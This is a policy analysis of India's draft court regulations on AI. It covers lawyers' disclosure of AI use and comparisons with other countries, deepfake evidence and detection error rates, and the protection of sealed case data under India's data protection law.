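Lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, but false citations keep appearing. Even the New York committee, which opposed mandatory disclosure, called reports of them "surprisingly persistent". A certificate could help prevent harm, because it would remind the lawyer to check the document before signing and show the judge which filings may need a closer look. It would also give the court a reason to ask how the lawyer checked the AI's output.

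The argument for requiring a declaration is stronger for people without a lawyer. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, briefly considered them in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The council said that judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties but not on an unrepresented person's legal submissions. A declaration might at least alert the court that the material could be inaccurate or fictitious, though litigants might ignore the requirement. The council did not reach a conclusion on this point.

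In the Bar and Bench column *AI-assisted filings need a court-ready provenance record*, Sharma called for filings to have a record of how AI contributed to them. If lawyers kept such records and produced them only on request, courts could investigate a suspicious filing without reading a long form for every other filing.

However, a certificate shows only that someone used AI, not that anyone checked the result. A lawyer who read none of the precedents would file the same certificate as one who read them all, unless Annexure I also covered verification.

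A lawyer's certificate would not have prevented the errors in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* either, where the bank said the tribunal had found the six defective precedents through its own research. A declaration by the tribunal might have prompted the appellate tribunal to look up the precedents. The courts' declaration is therefore at least as important as the lawyers', and the final rules should specify where it must appear.

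### SCAORA's objections

SCAORA called the duty "unjustified", according to Bar and Bench. It argued mainly that advocates are already personally responsible for everything they file, whether or not they used AI, so a separate disclosure would only add paperwork.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that responsibility mostly matters after a mistake, while a certificate might help to prevent one. SCAORA's argument also does not cover people who represent themselves, because they have no professional duties as advocates. But a judge should check important precedents even when the lawyer did not use AI, so a certificate on a lawyer's filing may not change much.

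SCAORA also argued that disclosure could prejudice litigants or influence the judge. A judge who sees the certificate might assume that the lawyer was careless and give a sound argument less weight, which would harm the client. This is plausible, but Bar and Bench's account of the submission mentions no evidence for it.

Courts could test the claim by giving judges the same written arguments with and without a certificate. They would need to measure both how often the judges checked the citations and how persuasive they found the arguments. More checking would be a benefit of disclosure, but if judges thought less of a sound argument because of the certificate, that would be the prejudice SCAORA fears.

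The risk of prejudice also depends on how many filings carry a certificate. If nearly all of them do, a certificate cannot make one client look worse than another. A threshold would make certificates more informative, but it would also make the filings that carry them stand out. The two main objections to the draft therefore conflict, because the accountants' proposed threshold could increase the risk of prejudice that concerns SCAORA.

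SCAORA's alternative avoids this difficulty. Lawyers already file a certificate with a Special Leave Petition, which asks the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. SCAORA would amend the certificate to require lawyers to certify that they have personally verified every citation, precedent and statutory authority. Every lawyer would make the same statement, so it would not show who had used AI. It would also cover false citations copied from an old pleading or another lawyer's notes.

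This is a better response to invented precedents than the draft's certificate, because it requires the lawyer to confirm that they did the checking. But it would not cover mistranslated documents, invented facts, or citations that a judge or tribunal finds independently, and other courts would need their own versions of it.

### The accountants' objection

The Surat accountants argue that almost every filing now involves some AI, so "a certificate that accompanies everything certifies nothing". They also fear that registries will reject filings over missing or defective declarations. They see the real safeguard as regulation 43(6), which makes filers fully responsible for false AI-generated material.

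Defenders of the draft could reply that a rule without a threshold is easier to apply. Lawyers could disagree about what counts as "substantive content", such as whether they need a certificate when AI puts the client's documents in date order or reorganises an argument that the lawyer wrote. The working group behind the Civil Justice Council's paper was itself divided on whether rules should cover legal research software that uses AI.

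But the draft's rule is clear only if lawyers know which of their programs contain AI. A threshold based on content would depend instead on whether software wrote part of the document, which lawyers are more likely to know. It should also reduce objections from the registry, because a missing certificate would no longer suggest that the filer had forgotten it. The final rules could add examples for borderline cases and state that a missing certificate is never a reason to refuse a filing.

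Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court shares the accountants' concern about paperwork. At a conference in August 2026, she said that disclosures "all become templated affidavits" (Thyagarajan, *AI disclosure will make lawyers’ lives difficult*). She pointed out that lawyers already have to make scanned documents searchable and file them electronically. She also argued that the opposing side is likely to spot fabricated material and tell the court.

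That protection works best when both sides have competent lawyers with time to check. It is much weaker when one side is a tenant without a lawyer, or when only one side appears at an urgent hearing. An appellate tribunal missed the false precedents in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* even though the case was contested.

### Rules in other countries

Supreme Court Observer says that England and Wales, Australia and parts of Canada generally make lawyers verify AI-generated material but do not require disclosure. This is broadly right for England and Wales, but there are exceptions in Canada and Australia. In a December 2023 notice, Canada's Federal Court required parties to declare AI-generated content in documents they had prepared for litigation. The Supreme Court of New South Wales also has detailed rules. The Civil Justice Council's paper describes these and the rules of several other courts.

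| Place | Must lawyers disclose AI use in written arguments? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| India (draft) | Yes, for any AI tool | The court may ask about the tool, its contribution and the checks |
| New York State | No, as a matter of statewide policy | Signing a filing certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact or frivolous argument |
| England and Wales (recommendation) | No | Witnesses and experts make declarations about AI |
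| New South Wales Supreme Court | Indirectly: lawyers who use AI must confirm in the text that they have verified the citations | An affidavit must state that AI did not generate its content |
| Singapore | Not when filing | The court may ask for a declaration that the user followed its guidance |
| Northern District of Texas (US federal court) | Yes, for generative AI, on the first page | The judge may ask which parts AI helped to prepare |

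New York's rule took effect on 1 June 2026, two days before India published its draft. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a statewide policy that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose AI use when they submit papers. Individual judges may adopt a model rule under which a signature also certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed the document and that it contains no fabricated material. The order's definition of AI is also broad, but this matters less because no disclosure duty depends on the definition.

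New York adopted this policy after some of its judges had tried stricter rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), Justice Peter A. Weinmann required parties to name the generative AI program they had used, identify the parts it had produced and certify their accuracy. The advisory committee worried that different rules for each judge would confuse lawyers and discourage the use of helpful tools. It saw no reason for disclosure if the filer had carefully reviewed the document. That reasoning relies heavily on filers checking their work, and courts want a warning because some do not.

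England and Wales may adopt a narrower form of disclosure. In its final report in October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended against requiring lawyers to make a general declaration of AI use in their pleadings and written arguments. It also rejected a general duty to name the tools they used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to put the recommendations into effect.

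In the earlier consultation paper, the council's main concerns were that declarations could raise more questions for the court to resolve and add to delays, and that it may be hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used AI as it becomes part of ordinary legal software. The council did not think rules needed to cover spelling and grammar checks, transcription or formatting.

It was stricter about evidence. A witness to the facts would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that this protects evidence given in the witness's own words. Expert witnesses could use AI in this way, but would have to give enough detail for the other side and the court to test their evidence.

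India's draft uses the same certificate for arguments and evidence, although the reasons for disclosure are much stronger for evidence. A judge can look up a precedent without knowing who or what found it, but cannot look up whether a witness remembered a red car or a chatbot added the colour to make the statement more vivid. New York treats evidence separately and does not apply its policy against disclosure to it.

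A better rule for India would require lawyers to certify that they have verified their citations, and witnesses and experts to declare any AI use that affected the substance of their evidence. Courts could keep the power to ask further questions about any filing, which is close to Singapore's approach. Judges would receive far fewer certificates than under the current draft, and each would contain useful information.

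Courts also disclose their own use of AI in different ways. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes to the public how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. India's draft would require notice to the parties in individual cases, which is more useful to someone who wants to challenge a faulty transcript or translation.

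No country in this comparison has fully solved the problem of litigants without lawyers. The Civil Justice Council called for urgent work on guidance for them. New York's model rule covers them, but the advisory committee recognised that they may not know the rules lawyers know, and is considering written guidance and videos. Indian courts could give these litigants a one-page form in their own language, with a warning that chatbots invent cases, a question about whether they have looked up each case they cite, and instructions for finding judgments in the Supreme Court's free online collection.

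## Synthetic evidence and deepfakes

Several provisions of the draft apply to AI-generated sound, images and video, although it does not use the word "deepfake". Most of these provisions require people to disclose synthetic material, which forgers will not do. The certificate that Indian law requires for electronic evidence does not solve this problem, because it can show that a file has not changed but not that the events in it happened.

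### The provisions that apply

A deepfake is synthetic sound, image or video that passes as a record of a real person or event. Four provisions of the Supreme Court of India's draft are relevant:

- Regulation 3 defines synthetic data as sound, images, video or text that an AI system has generated or modified and that "mimics statistical properties of real data". It must not be "directly collected from real-world events or persons".
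- Regulation 20(1)(h) forbids anyone to submit AI output "as an independent source of evidence without full and transparent disclosure" that AI generated it.
- Regulation 43(5) requires anyone who uses synthetic data in a judicial proceeding to tell the court.
- Regulation 44 creates an AI Content Verification Authority to oversee, operate and update "verification standards, tools and protocols" for content from generative AI.

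The definition of synthetic data suits machine learning better than evidence. Developers use the term for artificial records they create to train or test a model, such as a table of imaginary patients. A fake recording of a phone call probably also meets the definition, since nobody recorded a real conversation.

The draft's definition of an AI system may also exclude tools used before a case begins, because it describes software that performs tasks "in connection with any Court process". For example, a man might clone his business partner's voice with a phone app a year before suing him, when there is no court process. A judge would probably apply the disclosure rules anyway, because the draft allows exceptions to its definitions where the context requires them, but the final rules should cover synthetic evidence regardless of why it was made.

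The draft also does not define "independent source of evidence". It probably means AI output that a party offers as proof in its own right. If an engineer uses an animation to explain to the court how a bridge collapsed, the animation only illustrates the engineer's evidence. A chatbot's estimate of the value of a plot of land, filed without a valuer's report, would be independent evidence.

The *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) from DSCI, an Indian data security industry body, omits this qualification and describes a ban on all undisclosed AI-generated evidence. Regulation 43(5) would require disclosure of the engineer's animation in any case. The difference still matters because a chief justice could relax regulation 43(5) but not regulation 20, and only regulation 20 carries the remedy in regulation 52.

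Regulation 44 does not specify who the new authority's members would be, who could refer an exhibit to it or whether it would examine individual exhibits at all. *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* (Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, 2026) describes the authority's job as ensuring that people disclose their use of AI, but the regulation mentions only verification. Each Appropriate Authority would have to set up its own such body, so the Supreme Court and the 25 High Courts could have 26 of them, with different tests for the same video.

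The authority's remit also has a logical problem, because it covers content that generative AI has produced, and in a dispute over a suspected deepfake the court still needs to find out whether AI produced the content.

### A prohibition inside a definition

The draft's definition of generative AI also bars anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosure and central verification. Read literally, this covers pleadings drafted by chatbots as well as suspicious videos.

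Conventus Law reads the definition broadly, as a response to fabricated citations and inaccurate legal summaries as well as synthetic material. This reading fits the definition's wording but not the rest of the draft, because Regulation 43 lets the court ask how filers checked AI-assisted material. The court would have little reason to ask if a central body had already verified every document.

It is also unclear what the central body would verify. The body could check a pleading's citations, but not whether a tenant paid the rent in March, which is for the trial to decide. An openly synthetic reconstruction cannot be authentic in the way a recording can, although an expert could check whether it matches the measurements used to make it.

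The simplest solution would be to move the rule to regulation 43 and limit it to material that a party offers as evidence of a fact. Central verification could then apply only when the other side gives a reason to doubt the material or the judge doubts it. This would exempt ordinary pleadings and leave the examiners more time for contested recordings.

### Reconstructions, enhanced recordings and forgeries

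| Exhibit | Does the draft require disclosure? | What the judge most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated reconstruction of a road accident, presented as a reconstruction | Yes | Which measurements and assumptions it uses |
| Genuine security footage that AI has sharpened | Yes, as AI-assisted evidence; it may not count as synthetic data | What the original footage shows |
| A forged phone call, presented as genuine | Yes, but the forger will not comply | Whether the conversation took place |

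Disclosure is most useful for the reconstruction. Once the judge knows that AI generated the video, the other side can question the person responsible about the car's assumed speed or a witness's position. The main danger is that a realistic video makes a disputed assumption look like an established fact. Showing a second version based on the other side's assumptions would reduce this danger.

Enhancement is harder to assess because the recording began as a real one. Software that sharpens a blurred number plate may fill in missing detail with whatever is most likely, producing a clear digit that the camera never captured. The draft's definition of synthetic data includes data "modified" by AI but excludes data collected directly from real events, so it is unclear whether sharpened footage counts. Regulation 43(3) fills this gap with a general duty to disclose AI-assisted evidence, but only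 if the person filing the footage knows AI was involved. They may not know, because many phones process photographs automatically.

The court should therefore always receive the original as well. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Legal Note on Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* describes a similar practice for converted files, where the party presents digital fingerprints of both the original and the converted version. The fingerprints show that the files differ, but the court can only learn what changed by comparing the files themselves.

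When evidence is forged, the duty to disclose mainly gives the court another ground for punishing someone after it has discovered the fraud. Fabricating evidence is already a crime in India. The draft's remedies add little, since suspending an AI system cannot stop a forger who uses a private laptop.

Written records can be forged as well as video and sound. The International Bar Association's *Actual intelligence v artificial intelligence* describes a dispute over who wrote a piece of software, in which generative AI was used to fabricate old digital records. A false email or backdated log may be harder to spot than a false video because it has no face or voice to examine.

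The draft could also be unfair to people who file a forgery without knowing it. Regulation 43(6) gives the person who submits fabricated AI material "full responsibility" for it. A woman might file a threatening voice note that she believes her former husband sent, when someone else had faked it. The court could consider her honesty when deciding what order to make, but the final rules should expressly distinguish forgers from people they have deceived.

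### India's labelling rules

India also regulates synthetic media outside the courts. Amendments to the Information Technology Rules, in force since February 2026, require online services that let people create realistic synthetic sound or video to label it prominently. Where technically feasible, the services must also embed permanent metadata about its origin in the file. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers.

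These labels could help a court identify a deepfake made with a compliant service. But a missing label proves very little, because a forger can use software that adds none, or play the clip on one device and record it with another.

The labelling rules handle enhancement better than the draft does. They exempt good-faith editing, such as noise reduction and colour adjustment, if it does not materially alter the meaning. Courts should not adopt the whole exemption, since a small change to a recording can decide a case. But the distinction between cleaning up a recording and changing its substance would be a good way to decide which exhibits need an expert.

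### What the electronic evidence certificate proves

The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023, replaced India's evidence law of 1872. Under section 63, a copy of an electronic record is admissible without the original if it meets certain conditions. For example, the device must have been in regular use, and any fault in it must not have affected the record.

The party must also file a two-part certificate. In Part A, the party identifies the device, states who controlled it and gives the file's hash value. In Part B, an expert identifies the device and gives the hash value again. Both need only state these things to the best of their knowledge and belief.

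A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel almost always produces a different hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical. If the police calculate the hash of a recording when they seize a phone, the court can later check that nobody has edited the file since then.

But the hash doesn't show what happened before someone calculated it. Suppose a man generates a fake call on Monday, saves it on his phone, calculates the hash on Tuesday and files the recording on Wednesday. The hashes will match, and an expert could complete Part B truthfully without listening to the call. TaxGuru's *Electronic Evidence Under Section 63* likewise notes that a valid certificate does not by itself establish a record's authenticity or weight.

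The form also has a smaller technical weakness in that it accepts MD5 and SHA-1, two old hashing methods for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. A forger who prepared both files in advance could exploit this, so courts should insist on SHA-256, which the form also offers.

The Pune Bar Association argued that the certificate placed an extremely onerous burden on ordinary litigants. On 22 May, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in *Pune Bar Association v Union of India* (2026), referring to the challenges that AI and deepfakes pose for electronic evidence. It compared a hash to a fingerprint and called it "a sure way of identifying and verifying digital data". A hash does identify a file, but the Court goes too far in treating it as a way to ensure authenticity as well as integrity, because a forged recording also has a hash.

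The Supreme Court left open who may sign Part B. The Madras High Court had held that only examiners approved by the government under the Information Technology Act could sign it, and the association said there were only a handful of them. The Supreme Court held that this finding is not a binding precedent and suggested that a judge could accept someone else with proven skill in computer science and cyber forensics.

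A flexible rule makes sense for Part B, since calculating a hash takes little time or expertise. Deciding whether a voice is synthetic is a separate task, and courts should not assume that an expert who has signed the certificate has done it or is able to.

Section 63 makes a properly certified record admissible, and other law prevails over the draft where the two conflict. A judge therefore probably could not exclude a certified recording merely because the party broke the draft's rules by failing to disclose that AI generated it. But the judge could give the recording no weight and penalise the party.

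A forged exhibit would not automatically undo a judgment either. Under section 169 of the evidence law, wrongly admitted evidence is not a reason to reverse a decision that enough other evidence supports. This is much more lenient than the Supreme Court's July rule on invented precedents, although a fake video can mislead a judge at least as badly as a fake citation.

### How experts look for forgeries

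According to Mondaq's *Deepfakes as Evidence*, forensic examiners compare hashes, study metadata, and look for traces left by file compression or AI generation. They can also check whether the file fits the device that supposedly recorded it.

A Delhi High Court order quotes a forensic report on two camera files. The laboratory examined the video frame by frame, listened to the sound and studied its waveform and frequencies. It reported "no indication of alteration" in the video. This is useful evidence that the video was not cut or spliced, but a wholly synthetic video might have no cuts or splices either. Examiners therefore need to test separately for AI generation, and the court should ask whether they did.

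Software detectors look for patterns that distinguish synthetic media from real recordings. They may do well on clean files from familiar AI models but badly on court exhibits. Messaging apps compress files, which removes fine detail, and a new model may leave traces the detector has never encountered. Short clips also provide less to analyse. In an article on Magzter, the fact-checker Rakesh Dubbudu said that existing detectors "can't conclusively prove" that a clip of less than ten seconds is synthetic.

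A court should ask for a detector's error rates on material similar to the exhibit in language, length and sound quality. A single accuracy figure from the supplier is not enough. Judges should also be cautious about trusting their own ears. A voice that sounds exactly like the accused is weak evidence that a call is genuine, because voice cloning is designed to produce that likeness.

The Indian government has funded work on detecting deepfakes. According to another Delhi High Court order, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a public research organisation, had a project to build a system for flagging synthetic images, video and voices. The project included a website where users could mark material as fake or authentic. These votes might help researchers find examples, but they would not be a basis for a finding in court.

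The draft might prevent courts from using some deepfake detectors. Regulation 20(1)(e) bans unexplainable AI systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights, and a program that reports only "86 per cent fake" gives a judge no reasons. Kennedys' *86% fake* warns that parties in US courts may challenge a detector that produces a confidence score without an audit trail. Regulation 19 allows AI to check whether documents are authentic, but only in administrative processes. Using a detector on a disputed exhibit at trial would need separate approval.

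*When Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Reddy, 2026) recommends a panel of court-appointed forensic examiners, a mandatory certification procedure for AI-generated media and new disclosure duties in the evidence law. The panel is the most promising for detecting forgery, because it does not depend on the forger's cooperation. If the courts paid for the panel, it would also help litigants who cannot afford an expert.

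### What a positive result means

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if forgeries are rare. Suppose parties file 10,000 recordings, of which 2 per cent are fake. A detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine recordings. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

- Of the 200 fakes, the detector flags 190 and misses 10.
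- Of the 9,800 genuine recordings, it wrongly flags 490.
- It therefore flags 680 recordings, of which 190, or about 28 per cent, are fake.

In this example, 72 per cent of flagged recordings would be genuine, but a judge who heard that the detector was "95 per cent accurate" might conclude that a flagged recording was almost certainly fake. A negative result would be much more informative, since only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged recordings would be fake.

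The answer depends heavily on which recordings the court tests and how well the detector works on them.

| Invented scenario, with 10,000 recordings | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Share of flagged recordings that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% are fake; the detector catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 2% are fake; the detector catches 70% and wrongly flags 15% | 140 | 1,470 | 9% |
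| 20% are fake; the detector catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

This is a strong argument against sending every exhibit through a central detector, as the draft's definition of generative AI might require. Hundreds of honest litigants would have to defend genuine evidence. If courts tested only recordings that someone had good reason to doubt, a larger share of the tested recordings would probably be forged, so a positive result would be more likely to be correct.

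Running the same file through a second detector may not help much, because both programs could make the same mistake on a noisy recording. Independent evidence is usually better. If a disputed file supposedly records a phone call, the telephone company's records can show whether the two numbers were connected at the time. The judge can also use the general power in section 168 of the evidence law to order a party to produce the original phone.

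### Genuine evidence that someone calls fake

Deepfakes also help people who want to deny real recordings. If an employee records a manager demanding a bribe, the manager can now say that AI generated the voice. IndiaLaw's *Deepfakes and Digital Evidence* argues that the mere possibility of fabrication shifts the burden of proof onto complainants in cases of sexual harassment, corruption and corporate fraud, and leads to long forensic inquiries. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens in India, but the incentive is clear, since the claim is easy to make and disproving it may require a laboratory.

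Indian courts are already dealing with claims that recordings are AI-generated. Thapliyal (2026), in *AI-Generated Voice Claim*, reported on 29 September that the Delhi High Court had ordered the Central Forensic Science Laboratory to examine a recording of an alleged extortion call. The real estate company BPTP Limited had submitted the recording. The order did not settle whether the voice was real or synthetic. It shows only that the court found the claim serious enough to seek expert help.

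A judge in a Delhi divorce case rejected photographs because of concerns about how common fabricated media had become, according to JurisHour (2025), which does not name the case. If that was the only reason, the decision was a mistake. The existence of deepfakes is weak evidence that a particular photograph is fake, and the same reasoning would exclude almost any photograph. The judge could have asked for the original files and questioned the person who took them.

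The evidence law gives a party some reason to raise a weak objection. Under section 57, an electronic record from proper custody is primary evidence, meaning the document itself, "unless it is disputed". The section does not specify how strong the dispute must be, so a bare allegation of forgery might remove a recording's status as primary evidence and force the other side to rely on a certified copy.

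Mondaq warns that the defence can use any break in a recording's chain of custody, the record of who has held the file and when, to support a claim that someone replaced or altered it. This is a particular problem for ordinary people. A harassment victim, for example, may have forwarded a voice note to a friend and then lost the phone, without thinking about a future trial.

The draft's disclosure duties apply to people who submit synthetic material, but not to people who falsely call genuine material synthetic. The final rules could require a party who alleges a deepfake to give a specific reason, such as an alibi or a mismatch with phone records. The other side would then have to produce the original file or explain its absence, and the judge could order an examination if real doubt remained. In civil cases, a party who made the allegation dishonestly should pay for the examination.

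In criminal cases, the accused should face a lower threshold for having a recording examined. A prisoner may have no access to phone records and no money for an expert, and may be able to say only that the conversation never took place. If the recording is central to the prosecution's case, that denial should be enough for the court to order an examination at public expense, because the prosecution must prove that the recording is genuine.

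## Confidential case data

Under the draft, courts would need prior approval, but not the consent of the people concerned, to send confidential case data to outside computer systems or to use personal data to train AI. India's data protection Act will add little protection, because its main duties start only in May 2027 and most of them will not apply to courts' judicial work. Suppliers would have to process sensitive data on the court's premises or in a "sovereign cloud", which the draft does not define.

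### The definitions

Three definitions in regulation 3 of the Supreme Court of India's draft determine which data the rules protect and when they treat it as leaving the court:

- **Court data** is any data that a court generates or possesses, including published judgments.
- **Sensitive judicial data** includes details that could identify parties, witnesses or their lawyers, and any other information that a court's work involves, "the unauthorised disclosure of which may cause harm".
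- **An external system** is any server, software platform or network that the court or the Appropriate Authority does not own, manage or directly control.

It is unclear whether the condition about harm applies to everything in the definition of sensitive judicial data. If it does not apply to identifying information, even a lawyer's name on a public cause list counts as sensitive. Children in a custody dispute are usually neither parties nor witnesses, so their details qualify only because disclosure may harm them.

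In its submissions on the draft, DSCI objects that the definition does not distinguish sealed documents from public case information. Courts might therefore protect public information too much and sealed files too little. DSCI wants several tiers that at least separate public information from data about victims of crimes against women and children. It also points out that sensitivity changes over time. A judgment, for example, is secret until the judge pronounces it and usually public soon afterwards.

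Dividing case data into tiers would probably make sealed files safer. If staff needed authorisation even to run a published judgment through outside translation software, the Appropriate Authority might start issuing blanket authorisations, and the draft does not prevent these from covering sealed files.

The definition of an external system also covers some government computers. A cloud run by the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the central government's IT agency, would be external unless the court managed or directly controlled it. A judge's personal phone would probably be external too.

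### A sealed family record

Suppose two parents are in court over custody of their children. The file contains a psychologist's report, bank statements and the address the mother moved to after leaving a violent husband. The judge has sealed the file, so only the court and the parties' lawyers may read it.

Regulation 10 gives sensitive judicial data "the highest standard of protection" and requires courts to process personal data only for a specific purpose and no more than necessary. Regulation 48 adds more detailed rules:

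- **Transfers:** Sensitive data may go to an external system only with the Appropriate Authority's written authorisation and with technical and contractual safeguards.
- **Data minimisation:** Courts must prefer AI systems that can do the job with less personal data.
- **Anonymisation:** Courts must anonymise personal data before using it to train or test AI, as far as this is feasible without making the data useless for the purpose.
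- **Access:** Only people who need personal data for their work may see it, and the Appropriate Authority must review the access rules every year.

A court should not give software that schedules hearings access to the whole case file. The software needs the case number, the stage of the case and the lawyers' available dates, but not a psychologist's report.

| What happens to the file | Who could permit it? | Does regulation 52 provide a remedy? |
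|---|---|---|
| A clerk pastes it into a public chatbot | The Appropriate Authority, in writing | Probably not, unless someone also uses the text for training or it reveals the judge's deliberations |
| A contractor processes it on an ordinary commercial cloud | Probably only a chief justice, by relaxing the hosting rule | Not for the choice of cloud alone |
| The court trains a model on it | The Appropriate Authority | Yes, if there was no approval and a party suffers harm |

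When the clerk asks a public chatbot to summarise the psychologist's report, the text goes to the chatbot company's servers. Without written authorisation, this breaks regulation 48. Deleting the names first would not solve the problem, because the report could still identify and harm the family.

The mother might never learn of the leak, because the draft requires the AI Secretariat to record data incidents but not to notify the people affected. The leak of her address could put her in danger within hours, so the final rules should require an immediate warning in such cases.

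It is unclear whether regulation 48 also binds the parents' lawyers, who have their own copies of the file. The regulation does not specify who must obtain authorisation, and regulation 2 applies the draft to the use of AI in courts' functions. A lawyer who gave a sealed report to a chatbot company would probably breach the sealing order and the duty of confidentiality anyway, but the final rules should state this expressly.

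**The contractor.** If the court hires a company to translate the file with AI, the Appropriate Authority must approve the company first. Besides terms on audits and liability, regulation 46(4) requires the contract to cover:

- ownership of court data and AI outputs, and access to them
- a ban on using the data for anything beyond the contracted work
- on-premise or sovereign cloud hosting for AI systems that process sensitive judicial data
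- a ban on retraining or modifying AI models with court data without the AI Committee's written approval

The draft rules would therefore not allow an ordinary commercial cloud, however secure. A sovereign cloud would probably still be an external system, so transferring data to it would also need written authorisation.

DSCI's earlier summary of the draft states that courts keep ownership of all court data and AI outputs. The contract clause is weaker because it requires the contract to deal with ownership but does not specify the owner. Regulation 46(9) is firmer about tools developed with court data, which the court must either own or have a permanent, royalty-free licence to use. If the court has only a licence, the company could perhaps sell the tool to other customers, even after improving it with confidential files.

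The list of contract terms also omits deletion. Data minimisation implies that the company should not keep the file after finishing the translation, but a fixed deadline for deleting all copies would be easier to enforce.

Regulation 20(1)(a) forbids using anyone's personal data to "train, test, or refine" an AI system without the Appropriate Authority's prior approval and, where it applies, compliance with data protection law. Regulation 20 calls all its prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable", but this one allows the use of personal data if those conditions are met. It is absolute only in that a chief justice cannot waive the need for approval.

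The draft gives no criteria for granting approval. The parents would have no right to object, although they gave the court their bank statements to get a custody decision, not to improve software. Mishra and colleagues argue that the draft assumes that possessing litigants' data settles how courts may use it. They want India's courts to adopt a policy on judicial data and, until then, to ban the use of such data, even if anonymised, to train any model that an outside developer built or a vendor operates.

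A total ban would limit the supply of Indian legal language that AI tools for Indian courts need, but published judgments could provide many examples, and courts could still train their own models. A sealed custody file is poor training material because a language model can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on, and removing one file's influence from a finished model is much harder than deleting the file from a server. The final rules could exclude sealed files from training altogether, which would make at least part of the prohibition absolute.

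### Why removing names may not be enough

To anonymise data under the draft, a court must irreversibly remove or alter personal information so that nobody can identify the person "directly or indirectly". Replacing the mother's name with "X" is therefore not enough if the remaining details identify her.

Suppose the published judgment mentions that X is a dentist in a particular district, has twins and returned from Dubai in 2023. The district might have 300 dentists, of whom 120 are women. Four of those women might have twins, and only one of them might have returned from Dubai that year. No single detail would identify her, but together they would, and her former colleagues would probably need only two of them.

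A reader may be able to identify the parties by entering the case number on the court's website or comparing the judgment with a news report. Software that removes only names, addresses and phone numbers would not prevent this.

Mishra and colleagues warn that researchers have found ways to re-identify people in anonymised data. They want the rules to acknowledge this and impose legal consequences on anyone who does it. Penalties could deter a company that holds a dataset under contract, but would do little to stop a curious neighbour from identifying someone.

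Removing more details also makes the data less useful. The mother's occupation may explain why the judge ordered a certain amount of maintenance, and a model trained on judgments without occupations or incomes would learn little about maintenance. Regulation 48 therefore requires anonymisation only to the extent that the data remains useful. But data that still identifies someone does not meet the draft's definition of anonymised data, so a court should treat it as personal data and obtain approval under regulation 20(1)(a) before training a model on it.

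Courts need to be especially careful before they publish personal data, because the data protection Act will not apply to personal data that someone makes public under a legal duty. If a court has a duty to publish a judgment, an AI company that copies it could process the personal details in it without following the Act.

### Judges' deliberations

Regulation 20(1)(i) forbids any use of AI that "may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations" or the independence of judicial decisions. Deliberations would include a judge's notes, unfinished drafts and discussions with other judges on the bench.

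If the judge in the custody case pasted a draft order into a public chatbot to improve the wording, the company running it would have the likely result before the parents did. The draft rules prohibit any use that endangers the secrecy of deliberations, and no one can authorise an exception. The Appropriate Authority can, however, authorise a transfer of sensitive judicial data, and the prohibition on training also has an exception.

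It could also affect approved tools. If a judge asked one of them whether a draft deals adequately with the father's income, the question alone would reveal part of the judge's thinking. The AI Secretariat would have a contractual right to inspect a supplier's system and "its underlying data", which could include stored questions and drafts.

But those records could also be the best evidence of whether a judge had checked an AI-written judgment. The draft does not resolve this conflict. One solution would be for the court to keep the records encrypted and let only an appeal court open them, if a party shows good reason to suspect that the judge did not decide the case independently.

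### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

Regulation 47 requires all AI systems in court processes to comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, most of which is not yet in force. A footnote in the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), gives the starting dates.

| Starting date | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board and the power to make rules |
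| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Duties of organisations, rights of individuals, exemptions and penalties |

The May 2027 deadline still stood in September 2026, when Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026) described how India's largest bank was preparing for it. If the draft took effect before May 2027, regulation 47 would require compliance with an Act whose main duties were not yet in force.

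Even after May 2027, most of these duties will not apply to judicial work. Section 17(1)(b) exempts a court's or tribunal's processing of personal data where it is "necessary for the performance" of a judicial function. In the custody case, the court could process the parents' data without their consent. The parents could not use the Act to see or correct the data, and the Act would not require the court to tell them about a leak.

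The exemption also covers the Act's special rules on children's data and data audits. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an October 2026 government order that clarified both sets of rules. Because of the exemption, the order should make little difference to a family court hearing a case.

Regulation 47 still has some effect despite the exemption. Under sections 8(1) and 8(5), a court will still be responsible for its own and its contractors' processing, and must take reasonable security measures to prevent breaches. But a court that relies on a valid exemption is complying with the Act, so regulation 47 cannot restore the duties that the exemption removes. If the drafters want families to be told about leaks, they need to put that duty in the rules rather than rely on the Act.

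The exemption also applies only when the processing is necessary. A judge has to read the psychologist's report to decide who gets custody, but a clerk does not have to paste it into a public chatbot. It would also be hard to argue that training a model on the report is necessary to decide any case. The full Act, including the duty to notify people of a breach, would probably apply to both the chatbot use and the training.

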